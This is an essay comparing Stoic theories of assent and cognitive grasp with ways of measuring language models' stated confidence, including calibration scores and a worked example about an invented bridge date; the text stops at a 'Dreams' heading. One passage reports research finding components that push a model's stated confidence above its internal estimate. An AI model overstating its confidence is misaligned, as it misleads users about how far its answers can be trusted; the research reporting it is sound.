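# Stoic assent and cognitive grasp as a test of when a language model's stated confidence counts as knowledge

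## The Stoic stages from impression to knowledge, and how a language model states confidence

Zeno of Citium founded Stoicism, a school of philosophy, in Athens around 300 BC. The Stoics developed a detailed theory of knowledge and defended it for some two centuries against the sceptics who had taken over Plato's Academy. According to the theory, the mind first receives an *impression* (*phantasia* in Greek), which is how things appear to it. It may then give its *assent* (*synkatathesis*), accepting the impression as true, or it may hold back. Whether a person ends up with an opinion or something better depends on which impressions she accepts and how firmly.

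Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, will usually answer a factual question and, if asked how sure they are, give a figure such as 90%. When, if ever, does an answer with such a figure attached count as knowledge? The Stoic theory helps because it distinguishes being right in a way that could not have gone wrong from being impossible to argue out of a belief, whereas the everyday word "sure" covers both. However, the Stoics were describing human minds, and it is disputed whether a program has anything to give assent with.

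### Impression and assent

The Stoics thought of the soul as a body, which other bodies can affect. Hensley explains in *Stoic Epistemology* that when a tree acts on someone's eyes, it changes her soul, and this change, called an impression, makes her aware of both the tree and the change itself. Human impressions have a content that a sentence could express, such as "this tree is tall", so they can be true or false. They need not come directly from the senses. Bailly's lecture notes, *Stoic Psychology*, list among possible impressions the thought that the square root of 9 is 3 and the thought that it is 7. Someone who has the second thought makes an error only if she accepts it.

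To assent is to accept an impression. In Hensley's example, someone looks at a tree and has the thought "this is an oak". At first she only entertains the thought. If she assents to it, she forms a belief. If the light is bad, or she knows that she confuses oaks with similar trees, she can withhold her assent, which ancient writers call *suspension of judgement*. Most assent is automatic, but the Stoics held that it is still up to us, since a person can step back from any impression and decline it.

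### Zeno's hand

Zeno used to teach the stages with hand gestures. He held out his hand with the fingers stretched to show an impression, then closed them a little to show assent. He made a fist to show *cognitive grasp* (*katalepsis*, a word for seizing something, which he was the first to use in this sense). Finally, he squeezed the fist hard with his left hand to show *firm knowledge* (*episteme*), which belongs only to the *sage*, the Stoic ideal of a wise person.

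The story comes from Cicero's dialogue *Academica*, available in English on the website Attalus. Cicero is speaking for the sceptics against Lucullus, whose side insists that even an unwise person can grasp many things. Cicero answers that, by Zeno's own account, such a person knows nothing. Catulus, who is sitting there, does not know that it is daytime, and Hortensius does not know that the party has gathered at his country house. Cicero adds that the Stoics do not usually say who is or ever has been wise. His argument depends on the difference between the fist, which stands for grasp, and the clasped fist, which stands for knowledge, and the Stoics would have accepted that difference.

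Görler, in *Zur stoischen Erkenntnistheorie*, argues that assent and grasp happen at the same time, although Zeno's gesture shows them one after the other. The Stoics defined a grasp as assent to a particular sort of impression, so a person who accepts the right sort of impression also grasps it. When the sage does this, the result is immediately firm knowledge. Only the impression has to come first, and Zeno showed the states in turn because a hand cannot show them any other way. Many scholars have instead read the gesture as a sequence in time, in which the mind first assents, then grasps and at last knows. Pigliucci's popular essay *Stoics vs Skeptics* treats it as a single scale of increasing understanding, from perception up to knowledge. Görler allows that the gesture may also suit the course of a life, in which a learner grasps things more and more often and might in the end never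 go wrong.

The single scale fails for a similar reason. The theory has two quantities, although the tightening fingers suggest only one. The impression that the person accepts changes between the half-closed fingers and the fist. The clasped fist adds a change in the person, whose other knowledge and skill in argument now hold the grasp in place.

### Opinion, grasp and firm knowledge

Sextus Empiricus, a later sceptic whose books preserve much of the surviving Stoic theory, describes the division in *Against the Professors* (7.151–152), which Hensley quotes in translation. Firm knowledge is a grasp that is "secure and firm and unchangeable by reason". *Opinion* (*doxa*) is "weak and false assent". Cognitive grasp lies between them and is assent to a *cognitive impression*, one that is true and of a kind that could not turn out false. Sextus adds that only the wise have firm knowledge, only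 the unwise have opinions, and both have grasps.

Sextus's wording leaves a gap between opinion and cognitive grasp. Suppose someone sees a figure far off, takes it for her friend, and is right. At that distance the impression could easily have been false, so she has not grasped anything. But Sextus's definition of opinion requires a false belief, and hers is true. The anthologist Stobaeus counts any assent to a non-cognitive impression as opinion, which would cover her case. Hensley finds the evidence split on whether the Stoics allowed true opinions and withholds judgement. The wider usage suits a discussion of machines better because it covers lucky guesses, so "opinion" here will mean weak assent or assent to a non-cognitive impression.

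Arcesilaus, the head of the Academy who began the sceptics' campaign, made a different objection, that the middle category seems to have no members of its own. Everyone is either wise or unwise, so the category looks empty if a wise person's grasp is always firm knowledge and an unwise person's always falls short of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy accepts that any particular grasp belongs either to knowledge or to what the Stoics called ignorance, depending on whose it is. But it defends the category because the Stoics needed something from which an unwise person could start. For example, ordinary people standing in a sunny field at noon grasp that it is day. *The Starting-Points for Knowledge* (2022) reconstructs how Chrysippus, the third head of the Stoic school, thought they could begin to strengthen these insecure grasps and turn them into knowledge.

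A grasp is insecure when the assent is *weak*, meaning that an argument could overturn it. If no argument could, the assent is *firm*. Even a bad argument can reveal weak assent. If someone correctly takes a tree for an oak but gives way when a stranger remarks that leaves like these belong to a dogwood, her assent was weak. Firm assent takes more than stubbornness. Hensley points out that a man who clings to an unjustified belief does not have knowledge, however certain he feels; there must be no rational grounds available that could or should change his mind. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the knower has to understand what makes the claim true and why each argument against it fails, which takes training in logic and a body of other knowledge into which the claim fits.

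Görler thinks "weak" instead describes assent that people give too hastily, out of weakness, to impressions that are still unclear. He cites a warning against being dragged along by non-cognitive impressions, from a damaged Herculaneum papyrus that is probably a work of Chrysippus. On his reading, nobody would have called an ordinary person's successful grasp weak, only changeable. The disagreement matters more for the history of the word than it does here, since on both readings an ordinary person can lose their grasp under argument.

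None of these grades is a percentage. Firm knowledge "does not come in degrees", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, and Hensley opens with a comparison from Plutarch in which a man an arm's length below the surface of the sea is drowning just as much as one five hundred fathoms down. The sources do distinguish weak from firm assent, but that distinction concerns what would happen if someone argued back, whereas a percentage states how sure a person is. A tourist who is 99% sure of the way to the station but gives it up when the first local frowns has weaker assent than a gambler who is 60% sure of a horse and stays at exactly 60% whatever the tipsters say.

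The English word "knowledge" is also ambiguous, because it sometimes translates *katalepsis* and sometimes *episteme*. Hensley calls the two "cognition" and "scientific knowledge", while the English *Academica* uses "comprehension" and "knowledge". Nawar (2014), in *The Stoic Account of Apprehension*, uses "apprehension" for *katalepsis* and remarks that it is close to what people now ordinarily mean by knowledge, while *episteme* is a greater achievement. A model's confident answer could therefore count as knowledge by either of two standards. The lower standard requires the answer to be true and of a kind that could not have been false, and the higher one also requires that no argument could dislodge it. Even the heads of the Stoic school did not claim to meet the higher standard.

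### How a model produces an answer and a confidence

A language model works on *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it computes a probability for every token that might come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again until the answer is complete. *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) concludes that a model sorts continuations only by how likely they are, not by whether they are true. This is right about the output step, but whether something inside the model tracks truth before that step is a separate question, on which there is some evidence.

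In an example used from here on, a user asks when a little-known bridge opened. The model answers 1931 and states 90% confidence. The bridge and all the figures about it are invented.

One measure of a model's confidence is the probability it assigns to each token of its answer. Suppose the model writes "1931" as two tokens, "19" with probability 0.80 and "31" with probability 0.45. The whole answer then has probability 0.36. Because this product shrinks as answers get longer, Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, take the geometric mean, which here is the square root of 0.36, or 0.60. This score measures how likely the tokens were given the preceding text, so it changes when that text changes. Kim and Kang took answers from five open models on four sets of questions, kept each answer fixed, and varied only the wording before it. The average score was 0.149 after the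 bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had produced the answer. Token probabilities are not available for many commercial models.

Anyone can ask a model to state a number, however. Kim and Kang ask the model for its best guess and a probability between 0 and 1 that the guess is correct. *Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses four-option multiple-choice questions and asks for a figure from 0 to 100, where 25 means a pure guess. Other prompts ask for several candidate answers and make the model divide its confidence among them, so a high figure for 1931 leaves little for 1913.

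What such a number amounts to is a matter of argument. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) treats it as simply more text: from its training the model has learned how people express confidence, and not how often they are right when they do. An experiment at Google DeepMind gives some reason to think there is more to it. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, examined the internal activity of an open model, Gemma 3 27B, while it rated its own short answers. They found a signal for the rating at the line break directly after the answer, at an earlier stage of processing than the point where the model writes the rating out. They then took the activity at that line break from a question with a low rating and planted it in a question with a high one. The rating fell, although the question and the answer stayed as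 they were. The signal also explained variation in the ratings that token probabilities did not. In these models, then, the number draws on an evaluation that the model makes while answering, at least in part. (Restoring the signal after the researchers had scrambled the answer brought back only some of the original confidence.)

Even so, the stated number may not be trustworthy. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) identifies a small group of components that raise the stated figure whether or not the answer is right, and reports large improvements from adjusting ten of them. The two results are compatible, because a model can form a usable estimate and then state a higher one.

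Models also express confidence in words. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) defines hedging language as words or phrases that soften a statement, such as "somewhat" or "possibly". For the bridge, this might be "it probably opened in 1931". Comparing such an answer with others requires turning "probably" into a number. Wang and Zhang's review, *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (2026), describes the usual methods. Researchers write a table of values by hand, fit one to a small set of graded answers, or have another model judge the phrase in context. "I am not very sure" might become 0.3. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* also cites a finding by Ulmer and colleagues that models favour decisiveness and hedge little. If so, readers can infer less from a missing "probably" in a model's answer than in a careful person's.

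The remaining signal is agreement across samples. The software can pick tokens with some randomness, so the same question may get different answers on different runs. If the model gives 1931 in seven runs out of ten, 1913 in two and 1934 in one, its agreement on 1931 is 70%. With longer answers, an auxiliary model has to decide which ones mean the same thing. Wang and Zhang used five runs per question in their tests. The method is based on the idea that a model that keeps giving one answer is more likely to be right, but a model can make the same mistake every time. Agreement among runs of one model is also not agreement among separate witnesses, which matters for the claim that knowledge needs confirmation by peers.

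The invented model is therefore 90% sure by its own statement, 60% by its tokens and 70% by agreement. Here, *stated confidence* means what appears in the output, in numbers or words, and *internal confidence* means what researchers estimate from token probabilities, hidden activity or repeated samples. Some methods combine these signals, so the distinction is not always clear. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a method that uses the token probabilities of the stated number. It stops the model just after "0." and averages the ten possible next digits, weighting each by its probability. Wang and Zhang describe BSDetector, which weights agreement at 0.7 and the model's own verdict on whether its answer was correct at 0.3. If the model replied "correct" about the bridge, which counts as 1, its combined score would be 0.7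 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.79. Across the 24 methods they tested, mixtures of this kind did well under most conditions, though no method was best in all of them.

### Measuring whether the confidence is any good

A batch of answers marked right or wrong allows two separate checks on a model's stated confidence. *Calibration* is how closely the confidence matches the share of answers that are right. A well-calibrated model is right about 80% of the time when it states 80% confidence. *Discrimination* is how well the confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones, regardless of the exact percentages.

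The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A score of 1 means perfect ranking, and 0.5 means ranking no better than chance. Halving every confidence figure would not change the score, because only the order matters.

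The most common measure of calibration is *expected calibration error* (ECE). The researcher sorts the answers into bins by confidence, often ten bins of equal width, and finds the absolute difference between average confidence and the share of right answers in each bin. ECE is the average of these differences, weighted by the number of answers in each bin. The result depends somewhat on where the bins fall. ECE also treats the confidence score as a probability of being correct, though Kim and Kang note that a token score need not be one.

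The *Brier score* avoids bins. For each answer it takes the confidence as a number between 0 and 1, subtracts 1 if the answer is right or 0 if it is wrong, and squares the result. The score is the average of these squares, and lower is better. ffrench-Constant and colleagues prefer it because it rewards honesty, which a little algebra shows. Suppose an answer has a chance *p* of being right and the model states *q*. The expected score is

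*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*).

The last term does not depend on the model's stated confidence. The other term is zero when *q* equals *p* and positive otherwise, so overstating or understating confidence loses points.

If a model states 90% confidence in each of ten answers and gets six right, its confidence exceeds its accuracy by 0.90 − 0.60 = 0.30. Each right answer adds 0.1², or 0.01, to the Brier total, and each wrong one adds 0.9², or 0.81. The total is 3.30 and the average is 0.33. A model that stated 50% every time would get a better score, 0.25, on any ten questions. The table compares this case with other ways of attaching confidence to the same ten answers.

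| Confidence on the ten answers (six right, four wrong) | Average confidence minus accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% on all ten | +0.30 | 0.30 | 0.5 | 0.33 |
| 50% on all ten | −0.10 | 0.10 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 60% on all ten | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.24 |
| 90% on the six right, 80% on the four wrong | +0.26 | 0.38 | 1.0 | 0.26 |

The last two rows show that a model can do very well on calibration and very badly on discrimination, or the reverse. The model that puts 60% on every answer is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help a user tell which answers to believe. The model in the bottom row has the worst calibration error in the table, yet a user who had learned to trust only its answers with confidence above 85% would never be wrong on these questions. Kim and Kang's experiment shows that the ranking of answers by confidence can also change. Changing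 the text before the answer raised the average AUROC of the token score from 0.568 to 0.757, even though the answers and their marks stayed the same.

All these measures describe sets of answers, whereas the Stoic grades apply to one person's assent to one impression. If the model that dated the bridge to 1931 is perfectly calibrated, nine in ten of its answers at 90% confidence are right, but that doesn't show whether 1931 is one of them. The scores also don't measure whether the model would keep an answer when challenged. A model might put 90% on each of two correct dates, yet drop the first as soon as a user mentioned a plaque reading 1934 and keep the second despite any similar objection. Both answers would add the same amount to its Brier score.

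## The Stoic view that some impressions cannot be false

Cognitive grasp, the lower of the two Stoic standards, requires an impression that is true and of a kind that could not have been false. The Stoics did not think such impressions were rare. Anyone who looks at a tree from a few steps away, in daylight and with a clear head, has one. Sextus reports the definition that the school settled on in *Against the Professors* (7.248). In the translation that Hensley uses, a cognitive impression meets three conditions:

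1. It "arises from what is".
2. It "is stamped and impressed exactly in accordance with that very thing that is".
3. It is "of such a kind as could not arise from what is not".

Some ancient reports give only the first two clauses. The Stoics apparently added the third in answer to Arcesilaus, who had objected that a false impression might be exactly like a cognitive one.

### What each clause excludes

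Suppose someone hears the wind outside, sees a shadow and has the impression that a ghost is there. The first clause requires an impression to arise from "what is", which seems to exclude this one because there is no ghost. But the Stoics also held that only bodies can cause anything, so the impression must have been caused by the wind, the shadow and the person's own mind. All of those exist, so the clause, taken literally, excludes nothing. David Sedley raised this difficulty, and Nawar answers it by reading the first two clauses together, so that an impression must be caused by the thing it represents. The ghost impression fails this test because the wind and the shadow caused it. In *Stoics and Skeptics on Clear and Distinct Impressions* (1987, first published in 1983), Frede instead follows Cicero, who translated "what is" as "what is true". On that reading, the clause excludes any impression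 to which the mind has added something false.

The usual example for the second clause is Orestes, who killed his mother and later, while mad, took his sister Electra for a Fury, one of the goddesses who punish such murders. Electra existed and caused the impression, but it showed her as something she was not. (If the first clause already requires truth, as Frede thinks, the impression fails that clause too.) The language of stamping comes from sealing, and Sextus compares a cognitive impression to wax that has taken every marking on a ring. So the clause requires detail as well as truth. Nawar gives the example of the belief that the Eiffel Tower is between 1 and 10,000 metres high, which is true and may have come from the tower in the right way, but is too vague to count.

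Shogry, in *Creating a Mind Fit for Truth*, uses the second clause to exclude a less obvious case, an impression that is true only by luck. A graduate student reads the Saturday timetable and decides to catch the 12:15. It is actually Friday, when the train is due at 11:45, but it is running half an hour late. The student thinks that he will catch his train if he gets to the station at 12:10, and he is right, but only because the delay makes up for his mistake about the day. If the train had been on time, he would have thought the same thing and missed it.

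Hensley illustrates the third clause with the twins Castor and Polydeuces. Someone who cannot tell them apart looks at Castor in good light and has the impression that this is Castor. Castor caused the impression, and it is accurate. But Polydeuces would have given her the same impression, which would then have been false, so she ought to suspend judgement. Frede and Shogry think the third clause only spells out what the first two already require. Sedley and Julia Annas think it introduces a new feature, and Nawar agrees and identifies the feature as clarity.

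### How a person could recognise one

Someone who wants to accept only cognitive impressions needs a way to pick them out, and scholars disagree about how the Stoics thought this could be done. Perin and Reed read the Stoics as saying that cognitive impressions have a clarity and detail that no other impressions have, and that the person having one can notice this. Scholars call this reading *internalist* because the distinguishing feature lies within the experience. It has good support in Sextus, who describes a cognitive impression as so clear and striking that it "all but grabs us by the hair", and says it differs from other impressions as horned snakes differ from other snakes.

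Dreams and hallucinations can seem just as clear. In Euripides' play, Orestes shakes with fear at his Fury, which suggests that she did not look blurred to him. Cicero has Lucullus give the Stoic reply that dreams are never really clear, but sleepers are in no state to notice this until they wake, when they see the difference at once. Nawar thinks this adequately explains why dreams deceive people. But it does not show that a dream *could not* be clear, which the third clause requires. The reply also does little to address optical illusions, which deceive people who are awake.

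Frede has a different worry about internalism. If I must first judge that my impression is clear, something has to guarantee that judgement, so I must judge that it too is clear, and so on without end. Nawar replies that an impression has to be clear to me for me to be entitled to accept it, but I don't also have to have accepted that it is clear.

Frede's 1983 essay takes an *externalist* view, which Striker shares: a cognitive impression is one with the right causal history, whether or not the person can tell that it has one. Sextus lists five things that must be in order (7.424): the sense organ, the object, where the object is, how the impression comes about, and the state of the mind. Frede argues that when all five are in order, something that looks red is red. The right history can be defined without assuming that the impression is true, so the claim is not just that true impressions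 are true.

But a history of this sort is no use to someone who cannot inspect it. Nawar compares such a person to a shop clerk told to accept only genuine banknotes. A note is genuine because of where it was printed, but the clerk did not see the printing, so she needs a visible sign, such as a watermark. Frede has two replies. The first is that Stoic physics connects everything so closely that any difference in the conditions under which an impression arises should make some difference to the impression. The second is that the person need not look for that difference, because nature has built the mind so that cognitive impressions cause it to assent by themselves. A story in Sextus poses a problem for the second reply. Menelaus, who believed that Helen was on his ship, had a cognitive impression of the real Helen when he met her, yet he did not believe it. According to Shogry, Frede's later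 work seems to move towards internalism.

Nawar combines the two readings. The object must cause the impression, the impression must represent it accurately, and the impression must be clear in a way that the person can notice. This clarity is the mark that distinguishes such impressions. Menelaus is no longer a problem, because a clear impression inclines people to assent without forcing them to, and his clashed with what he already believed. To explain why clarity and the right history should go together, Nawar compares impressions to photographs taken on film. Cameras work in such a way that a sharp picture of a lady at a ball normally means that there was a lady at a ball. But he notes that there are also sharp photographs of flying saucers, and that flash photographs show people with red eyes. The analogy gives a reason to expect clarity and truth to coincide regularly, but the Stoics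 needed them to coincide always. Nawar calls this the crucial weakness of their account and offers no repair for it.

Shogry avoids the problem by dropping the claim that only cognitive impressions are clear. He agrees that all of them are, but thinks that other impressions, including that of the Fury, can be equally clear. On his account, a wise person avoids error because she knows when she is in a position to judge. Suppose that a snake puts its head out of a hole and withdraws it, and then a snake's head appears again. Someone who is no expert on snakes can see the head clearly both times and still be unable to tell whether it is the same snake. But she knows that she has never studied snakes, so she suspends judgement about which snake it is and accepts only that an animal is coming out of a hole. Expertise extends what a person can grasp. Lucullus, for example, marvels at musicians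 who recognise the *Antiope* from the first notes of the flute.

In the case of madness, Shogry relies on memory. As an episode begins, the room may seem to spin, and a sage who remembers this will distrust the clear impressions that follow. Cicero found it incredible that anyone could do so in the middle of a hallucination. Hercules, whom some Stoics counted as a sage, killed his own children believing they were his enemy's. Shogry replies that people can get better at remembering such signs with practice. He admits that this works only if mental failures are brief and give some sign when they start. He also leaves open whether anyone could manage it every time, which is a significant gap because a sage must never fail.

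The texts do not settle the matter. The horned snakes are hard to explain if history alone marks a cognitive impression. Shogry's best evidence that clarity is not enough is a passage in which Sextus describes deranged people whose impressions are true but not cognitive (7.247). Sextus never says these impressions are unclear, but he does say the people who have them often feel unsure and do not assent. This might mean that they notice something wrong with the impression itself or, on Shogry's reading, that they remember falling ill.

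### Impressions that are true by luck

In the same passage, Sextus says that these impressions are true "externally and by chance". He gives no example, so Shogry invents one in which a man is hallucinating pink elephants when a circus parades a pink elephant in front of him. In *Epistemic Luck in Stoicism*, Stojanović adapts a case from Sextus in which Theon dreams that Dion is standing beside him while Dion really is standing there.

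The Stoics believed that prior causes determine every event, so it is odd that they talked about chance. They defined it as "a cause hidden from human reasoning". Stojanović uses this definition to explain the passage, but allows that any reconstruction is partly speculative. Chrysippus said that a perception reveals both itself and the thing that produced it, as light shows itself and whatever it falls on. But a dream does not reveal what produced it, so nothing in Theon's image of Dion shows that his mind made it up. When the image turns out to be true, it is therefore true by chance, even though it had causes like everything else.

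If Theon believes his dream, his belief is left unclassified by Sextus's definition, which requires an opinion to be false, but counts as an opinion under Stobaeus's wider definition. Shogry sides with Stobaeus and cites Plutarch and another passage of Sextus (7.156–157) in support. Hensley leaves the question open. He grants that common sense allows for true opinions, such as the belief of someone who predicts an event on little evidence and turns out to be right, but he sees no guarantee that the Stoics agreed.

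The Stoic account of the sage gives some support to Stobaeus's broader definition. The Stoics said that the sage never holds an opinion and never assents to a non-cognitive impression. If all assent to non-cognitive impressions is opinion, these are the same rule. On the narrower definition, the ban on opinion would still allow her to accept non-cognitive impressions that happened to be true, and the Stoics would have needed a second rule to forbid this.

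For the Stoics, an answer that is true only by luck is not a grasp. This is where their standard differs most plainly from the scores that researchers give to language models. If a model correctly guesses that a bridge opened in 1931, higher stated confidence earns it a better Brier score, just as it would if the model had not been guessing.

### What would have to lie behind the 90%

The model in the running example dated the bridge to 1931 with 90% confidence. One can ask how it produced that answer without settling the separate dispute over whether a model has impressions or assents to them.

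On the internalist reading, something about the model's own state would have to mark the answer as true, and it would have to be something that never accompanies a false one. The figure of 90% cannot do this. If the model is well calibrated, one in ten of its answers at 90% is wrong, so an answer at 90% is of a kind that can be false, and the third clause excludes it. Only a model that was always right when it said 90%, and so was underrating itself, could treat the figure as a mark, and even a perfect record would not show that error was impossible. The internal signal that Kumaran and colleagues found in Gemma 3 might seem a better candidate, since it lies behind the stated number. But they showed that it influences the rating, which is a long way from showing that it never accompanies a wrong answer. (How well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones in practice is a question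 for measurement.)

For an externalist, the figure hardly matters compared with how the model arrived at 1931. The model could have reached that answer in at least three ways.

The model may have recalled the year. Training adjusts a model's weights so that it predicts text better, and some of that text may have mentioned the bridge. If reports of the opening led the model to answer 1931, the opening is among the causes of its answer. But the model might instead have learned that many bridges in the region date from the early 1930s, or confused this bridge with another of a similar name. In either case it would be right by luck. Any of these histories can produce the same answer with the same 90% confidence, and a user usually cannot tell which one did. One test is whether the model would have answered 1934 if the bridge had opened in 1934 and people had reported that. If it would still have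 said 1931, its answer has the same fault as the student's belief about his train.

Alternatively, the software might retrieve a document, such as a page from the county archive, and the model might take the year from it. This history is easier to inspect, because the user can open the page, but it can still go wrong in the student's way. Suppose the page concerns a different bridge, which opened in 1913, and the model transposes the digits. It then reports the correct year, 1931, and cites a real document. A user who saw only the citation would be reassured, while one who opened the page would find both mistakes. Even a faultless retrieval falls short of perception on Frede's account. He contrasts seeing that a tower is octagonal with knowing it only from a book. The proposition is the same, but only the person looking at the tower has what he calls an evident thought.

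The model may instead have calculated the year the bridge was finished. If the user mentions that work began in 1928 and took exactly three years, the model can add the two numbers. Frede allows that a proof gives an impression a history that guarantees its truth, though not a perceptual history. Someone who has proved that 2 + 2 = 4 cannot be wrong, but the number 4 did not act on her. Sextus objected that proofs are not bodies, so on Stoic principles they cannot cause impressions. According to Nawar, the Stoics answered that impressions form "in relation to" such things without being caused by them, which Sextus thought obscure. In the bridge example, the addition is beyond doubt, but the year is only as secure as the two facts the user supplied. It also matters whether the model really calculated. A model that writes out a sum may have recalled the result first, whereas a call to a calculator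 program leaves a record.

On Nawar's reading, a sound process must have produced the answer, and whoever accepts the answer must have access to a sign of this. Nawar treats clarity as that sign. For the 90% to play the same role, it would have to rise when the process was sound and fall when it was not. A model with the confidence-raising components that *Wired for Overconfidence* identified gives high figures in both cases.

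Shogry's reading suggests looking at the circumstances instead: whether the bridge is obscure, whether the software retrieved a document, and whether that document concerns the right bridge. Developers could build these checks into the software around a model, so that the 90% would rest on their results and not on how sure the model seemed. In the example, the bridge is obscure and there is no document, so the model should withhold the year. It could make a safer claim, as the person watching the snakes does, but this helps only up to a point, because "Some time between 1800 and 2000" has the same problem as the Eiffel Tower belief. The model also differs from Shogry's sage, who gets a warning when her mind starts to fail. Its errors about obscure bridges do not come in episodes, so there may be no onset for it to remember.

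### The senses and other people's reports

The comparison has a weak point, because recall and retrieval both depend on text, while the Stoics traced every impression back to the senses. Hensley explains that even thoughts about things no one can perceive use material from the senses. People think of Socrates because they have seen a bust of him, and of the void beyond the cosmos by contrast with the bodies around them. According to Frede, children start with the same kind of sense-impressions as animals, form simple concepts of colours and shapes from them, and go on to concepts such as "man" and "tree". A model that learned only from text started with sentences about trees instead of sense-impressions.

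This might matter because text leaves things out. Frede thinks that a clear perception represents an object in more detail than any description could, enough that it fits only that object. Someone who has never perceived a thing has to think of it in general terms that could each apply to something else. If that is right, a model can only ever have descriptions of the bridge, and these might fit another bridge, which brings back the problem of the twins. Shogry (2018), in *What do our impressions say?*, disagrees with Frede about perception and argues that a sufficiently complex sentence could state everything that an adult's impression conveys. The Stoics had a motive for such a view. Schwab and Shogry, in *Epicureans and Stoics on the Rationality of Perception*, argue that the Stoics identified success in knowledge with believing the right propositions, and that they took perception to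 be rational because only rational states put people in touch with propositions. If Shogry is right, the model's material is not inferior to perception just because it consists of sentences.

The objection about where the sentences came from remains. The model did not see the bridge open. At best, an onlooker did and told a reporter, whose article reached an archive and later a collection of training text. Nawar's causal condition, which requires the fact to cause the thought in an appropriate way, may be loose enough to allow this. He cites a Stoic account of divination, but raises only the possibility that some appropriate causes might not be perceptual. Frede is stricter. He holds that only perceptual impressions are cognitive in their own right, and that any other cognitive impressions depend on them for that status. On his view, the model's answer of 1931 would be cognitive, if at all,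 only derivatively, because of what the onlooker saw.

A person who reads the bridge's date in a guidebook also has it second-hand, as nearly everyone does with nearly every date in history. If second-hand origin alone ruled out a cognitive grasp, it would rule out most of what people think they know about the past, and models would be no worse off than their users. The person and the model differ in how they can check a report. The person has seen bridges and can visit this one, where the ironwork might make her doubt the date. A text-only model can compare a report only with other reports, so if forty websites have copied the same wrong year from each other, that year will look well supported. Models that also accept images are somewhat better placed because a user can show them a photograph of the bridge, though a photograph of its plaque would only give them another written report.

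## The sceptics' view that no impression is proof against error

Arcesilaus became head of the Academy around 268 BC. His main target was the third clause of the Stoic definition, that a cognitive impression could not arise from what is not. Cicero, in *Academic Questions* (C. D. Yonge's translation of the *Academica*), imagines how the quarrel with Zeno began. Arcesilaus asks what would happen if a wise man could grasp nothing and it were beneath him to hold opinions. Zeno replies that the wise man will hold no opinions, because he can grasp some things through impressions that meet the first two clauses. Arcesilaus asks whether that would still be so if a true impression could be just like a false one. Zeno sees that it would not, and adds the third clause. Arcesilaus agrees to the addition, then sets out to show that no impression satisfies it.

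### The argument, premise by premise

Cicero gives the argument four premises (2.83):

1. Some impressions are false.
2. Nobody can grasp anything through a false impression.
3. If two impressions do not differ, it cannot be that one of them gives a grasp and the other does not.
4. For every true impression there could be a false one that does not differ from it.

So no impression gives anyone a grasp of anything. The last three premises already yield this conclusion, but the first is useful because Epicurus denied it. He held that the senses never err, and that if even one sense impression were false, nobody could trust the senses again and nothing could be grasped. The Stoics admitted that some sense impressions are false. Cicero combines Epicurus's conditional with the Stoics' admission, so the sceptics' conclusion follows from claims their opponents made.

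Cicero reports that everyone accepts premises 2 and 3, so the dispute is entirely over premise 4. In H. Rackham's translation of Cicero's *Academica* (1933), the sceptics apply premise 3 both to impressions that are alike in every detail and to impressions that a person merely cannot tell apart. Premise 4 is far easier to defend if "do not differ" means only that a person cannot tell the impressions apart.

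Sextus argues that the Stoics' own rules lead to suspension of judgement (7.155). If there are no cognitive impressions, there is no cognitive grasp, so all things are beyond anyone's grasp and the wise person will suspend judgement. Snyder (2024), in *On the Meaning of Inapprehensibility in Academic Argument*, complains that modern reconstructions skip the step about "all things" and so turn an attack on Stoic claims about the world into one on human mental powers alone. On either reading, the wise person cannot safely assent to anything.

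That last step also depends on Stobaeus's broad definition of opinion, which allows opinions to be true. Lucullus in effect adopts this definition when he says that a wise man never assents to anything "either false or unknown".

Arcesilaus takes most of his premises from the Stoics, which protects him from the charge that he contradicts himself by believing that nobody should believe anything. Blackson's *Academic Justifications of Assent* compares his method to that of Socrates, who took his opponents' answers as premises and drew from them a conclusion they did not want. Someone can argue this way without accepting the conclusion. The Stoic Antipater later demanded that the sceptics at least admit to grasping that nothing can be grasped. Carneades, a later head of the Academy, replied that a person who says nothing can be grasped makes no exception, even for that claim.

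### Twins, eggs and seals

Cicero's defence of premise 4 starts with the Roman twins Publius and Quintus Servilius. As with Castor and Polydeuces, someone who could mistake Publius for Quintus does not grasp that he is seeing Quintus, even when he is.

The Stoics answered that no two things are exactly alike, down to single hairs and grains. Cicero finds this hard to believe. He suggests that the sculptor Lysippus could have cast a hundred identical Alexanders from the same bronze, and that one ring could leave a hundred identical marks in the same wax. The ring is an awkward example for the Stoics, who used the comparison with sealing wax themselves. But Cicero does not insist that the objects be identical, because even if all the statues differ somewhere, a viewer who cannot find the difference could still mistake one for another.

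Lucullus replies that people can learn to tell similar things apart. His arguments come from Antiochus, a former sceptic who had adopted the Stoic view of knowledge. Strangers could not tell the Servilii apart, but their family could, as a mother learns to distinguish her twins by seeing them every day. Some poultry keepers on Delos could look at an egg and say which hen had laid it. Cicero asks whether he must now send for an engraver to examine his wax seals, and adds that if seeing properly takes such rare skill, most people cannot see. That would be a problem for the Stoics, who held that ordinary people have many grasps, but recognising something as an egg does not require the Delians' training.

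Lucullus says that the sage withholds assent only when faced with things she has not learned to tell apart. He thinks her selectiveness counts against the sceptics, because if true and false impressions never differed, she would have to suspend judgement always or never. Cicero answers that a single deception is enough to make everything doubtful. If Publius can be mistaken for Quintus, he sees no reason why Publius could not also be mistaken for Cotta, another consul.

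This argument is poor as it stands, because someone who mixes up the Servilii may have no trouble telling either of them from Cotta. But it points to a better one. The sage's policy works only if she knows which cases are difficult, and the man who greeted Publius as Quintus presumably did not notice any difficulty. A language model that had confused two bridges with similar names would have the same problem. To withhold the date, it would have to detect that this was a question on which it makes such mistakes.

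### Dreams

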